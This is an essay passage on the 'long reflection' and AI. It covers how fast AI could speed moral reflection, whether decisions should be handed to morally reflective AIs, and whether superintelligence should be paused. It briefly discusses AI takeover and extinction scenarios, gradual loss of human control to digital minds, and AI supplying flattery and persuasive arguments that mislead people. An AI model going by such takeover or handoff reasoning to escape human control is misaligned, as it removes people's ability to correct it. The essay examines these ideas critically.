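MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If it sped up moral and political thought as much, the reflection might end quickly. In the description that MichaelA collected, the Global Priorities Institute had already allowed for "improved cognitive ability" but still expected the reflection to take tens of thousands of years.

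MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. He describes it in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. More exactly, its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with an even chance of that outcome and an even chance of a worthless one would just qualify. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but MacAskill thinks it unwise to assume that a viatopia must last a long time, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking quickly.

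*For A Deep Reflection* applies the same reasoning to the settlement of space. With AI doing much of the work, a few years might bring more moral progress than people could make in a thousand years. The paper argues for waiting because settlers would take their moral mistakes with them, the same reason MacAskill gave in 2018.

The charge of stagnation is much weaker if the reflection takes only a few years. Even if all growth stopped for five years, which nobody proposes, an economy that normally grows by 2% a year would end up about a tenth smaller than it would have been. Japan's two centuries of seclusion are not a useful comparison for a reflection that short.

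Calendar time can mislead, however, because AI would speed up other things too. If it packed a century of growth into a decade, a five-year halt would forgo fifty years of growth and leave the economy at less than 40% of the size it could have reached. The danger might speed up in the same way. At Ord's estimate of one in six per century, five ordinary years carry a risk of about 0.9%, but five years with half a century's worth of danger carry about 8.7%. A short reflection therefore helps most if AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up weapons and industry. It may well do so, because thinking through an argument does not require opening a factory or finishing a drug trial.

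That independence from the outside world is also a weakness. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so the longer people reason without checking against experience, the more likely they are to make a catastrophic mistake. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no error, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1% chance. Mathematicians can trust very long proofs because they can check each step separately. Nobody has a comparable check for moral arguments, although it would be some evidence for a conclusion if several AI systems reached it by different routes. The reader concluded that people should reflect while they expand into space, but the experience they gained from expansion would come from irreversible acts.

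Reflection can also come too late, even if it is fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot just make AI safe and then leave every other problem to it. They expect hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, about matters such as the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and whether a small group can use AI to seize power. Some of these decisions may come before any AI is wise enough to help with them. The forum reader who worried in 2020 about being forced to choose too early was therefore right to worry.

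### What people would have to do for themselves

Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, accepts that AI can speed up part of the process. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that the reflection could last weeks or months, and thinks they have conflated two activities, "learning" and "becoming". Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about facts. AI can do this very quickly, and people could act on the results at once if they were willing to defer to AI, as most people already defer to experts. Understanding the results for themselves would take longer.

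Becoming wiser means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges imagines an AI that scans someone's brain, runs countless simulations and reports that a wiser version of this person would give up their desire for revenge. The person still wants revenge. They can consider the report, but only going through the changes that would make them wiser could alter what they want. The simulations might also give conflicting results, and Torges sees no neutral way to choose among the procedures that produced them. A commenter on Dai's post similarly suggested that someone who reads world history before philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads philosophy first.

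Torges thinks AI could speed up the reflection more if there are moral truths for it to discover. Even then, people would have to come to want to act on those truths, some of which might at first seem abhorrent. AI could help as a mentor or friend, but people would still have to go through this change on the timescale of a human life.

This is a good argument against a reflection of weeks, but it doesn't support one of 10,000 years. People sometimes change their deepest values within a few years, for example after a war or a religious conversion. A whole society might need two or three generations. Growth could continue through a reflection of 75 years without reaching any physical limit, so the charge of stagnation would remain weak. But at a risk of one in six per century, those 75 years would carry about a 13% chance of catastrophe, and humanity would again have to make itself much safer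 first.

Digital people might get around the limit. A software copy of a brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original could live through eighty years in about a month. The copy would actually have undergone the change, as Torges requires, but everyone else would have to decide, without having undergone it, whether to adopt the values of people who had become strangers to them.

Dai doubts that more thinking would be enough at any speed. Dai thinks the name "long reflection" implies that people have only lacked time, and that AI which sincerely helped them think would solve the problem. Dai's alternative, the Long Self-Correction, extends the worry about human flaws to AI. An AI aligned with people, meaning one that reliably pursues their aims, would be aligned with something badly flawed. Flattery and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead people astray, and an AI could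 supply any amount of both. Dai lists these weaknesses among the flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI's help, and wants humanity to correct them before it builds very powerful AI. Dai's hope that this can succeed rests on the slow and rather mysterious progress people have made so far.

Commenters challenged both Dai's diagnosis and the remedy. Dai had cited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes before it collapsed in 2022, as evidence of overconfidence. One commenter thought fraud and bad incentives explained that case better. The same commenter defended status-seeking, which Dai counts as a flaw, as the reason most people do anything at all. They thought the real bottleneck was poor large-scale coordination. Another asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected the answer was "never".

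The last question is the hardest for Dai. People have often been both confident and terribly wrong, so the diagnosis is plausible whatever happened at FTX. But without a test of when the correction is complete, people could wait for it forever. Another commenter proposed the more modest goal of keeping errors small and slow enough for people to survive and learn from them. Humanity would then have to prevent only the few errors it could not undo, such as an AI takeover. This goal is close to Ord's rule, and Ord sees the long reflection and the self-correction as parts of one process.

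### Whether AI should make the decisions

One can accept much of Dai's view of human failings and draw the opposite conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because it could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with events. On this view, the AI should revise its values in response to moral arguments instead of preserving those of the twenty-first century.

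The proposal sets demanding conditions for handing decisions over to an AI. People should first have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, is good at philosophy, and changes its preferences only for good reasons. It should already have made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company. Before the handover, people should also spend a period making the largest decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

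Much of the case rests on two guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. By these guesses, if people stay in charge and end up with the unguided world, they lose more than 99% of the possible value. Someone who thought the unguided world would be half as good as the best would have much less reason to risk handing power to the wrong AI.

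Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to the idea of rule by a benevolent AI. Soon after moving to San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there regard it as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company said he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other, because superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it, and doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent.

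Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the complaint about democracy and gave three replies. First, people on the present course might deny rights to vast numbers of digital minds, which would be a larger exclusion. Second, humans could keep control of nearby resources while AI governed distant parts of space. Third, citizens in a representative democracy already hand decisions to others.

The comparison with democracy fails in an important way, because voters can remove their representatives at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog says that a hand-off would eventually require giving AI control of the legal system. Requiring AI to stay willing to revise its values would keep it from getting stuck, but would not let people take their power back. By Ord's standard the hand-off would be a major irreversible change, even if the AI went on reflecting forever. It could also happen gradually. One route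 that Bentham's Bulldog favours is giving political rights to digital minds, which might become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Each extension of rights could be just, and people might lose control without ever knowingly giving it up.

People who handed off to an AI would still have to do the work that Torges describes. They would have to choose between an AI that served their present values, one that served the values they might come to hold, and one that followed moral truths they might dislike. Torges points out that an AI cannot make this choice for them, because they would first have to decide which AI to trust with it.

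We could avoid most of Teslo's objections if AI did research and gave advice while people kept the final say over irreversible steps. This would be slower, and Bentham's Bulldog expects some decisions to come too fast for people to make well. But that is also a reason to delay the technology that would force them.

### Whether superintelligence itself should wait

Ord counts superintelligence among the "radical technologies and choices" that the reflection would delay. On this reading, his rule supports a targeted pause, in which people stop trying to build superintelligence but carry on with medicine, business and the AI they already have. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that advocates could present the pause as a promise to keep applying the AI of, say, 2031 to curing cancer and raising living standards around the world, while restricting anything more advanced.

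A targeted pause is much narrower than the general slowdown of technology that Ord rejected in 2020. He said that almost no one wanted a general slowdown, that it would be very hard to achieve, and that the few people who care about the long-term future would waste their talents by trying. A targeted pause would also need less supervision than the world government Hanson fears. Developers of the most advanced AI use huge data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors can find those more easily than they can watch every household. Supervision would become harder if better methods let small groups do the same work with ordinary equipment.

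Dai complains that calls for an AI pause do not specify "until when, and for what purpose". On Ord's conditions, a pause could end long before the reflection did, once the risk was low enough. But Ord also makes an exception for risks that people are sure they cannot avoid, which could undermine those conditions. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway may conclude that humanity cannot avoid the risk and go ahead, and its rivals can reason in the same way. The employee Teslo met already thought like this. Ord's conditions work for countries that can bind one another by treaty, but they would restrain very few companies acting alone.

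Others see aligned superintelligence as a means to security, which would place it in the first stage of Ord's plan. It might prevent engineered pandemics or help governments avoid war. Ord's estimates imply that existential risk from sources other than AI is roughly 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. If aligned superintelligence would remove all of that risk, a ten-year pause would add about 0.7 percentage points of risk, and it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI from 10% to less than about 9.3%. So even people who see AI as the way to safety have reason to wait, provided that a decade of work would make AI slightly safer. They would have no such reason if a pause merely let the least careful developers build superintelligence first.

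Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects to deciding whether to delay AI based on effects over billions of years, which he thinks nobody can predict. He bases the decision on people alive today instead. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress could have saved might die in that decade.

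With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. On Barnett's figures, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 12 points to be worth it. His figure for lives lost looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year and AI would not save all of them at once. But even a loss of 600 million lives would require a cut of 7.5 points, about ten times the cut required by the calculation from Ord's estimates. Most of that gap depends on whether one counts future generations.

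Barnett also argues that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation and might spread through space. Killing eight billion people would be a disaster, but unlike an asteroid impact, it would not leave the universe empty. Ord's reasoning gives this argument some support. He writes that humanity matters so much because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. An AI might respond to them too, but if it did not, its values would shape the future without anyone having asked whether they were good.

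Barnett believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. But if the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is anywhere near Ord's one in ten, it would be reckless to build superintelligence first and rely on accidents to learn how to make it safe.
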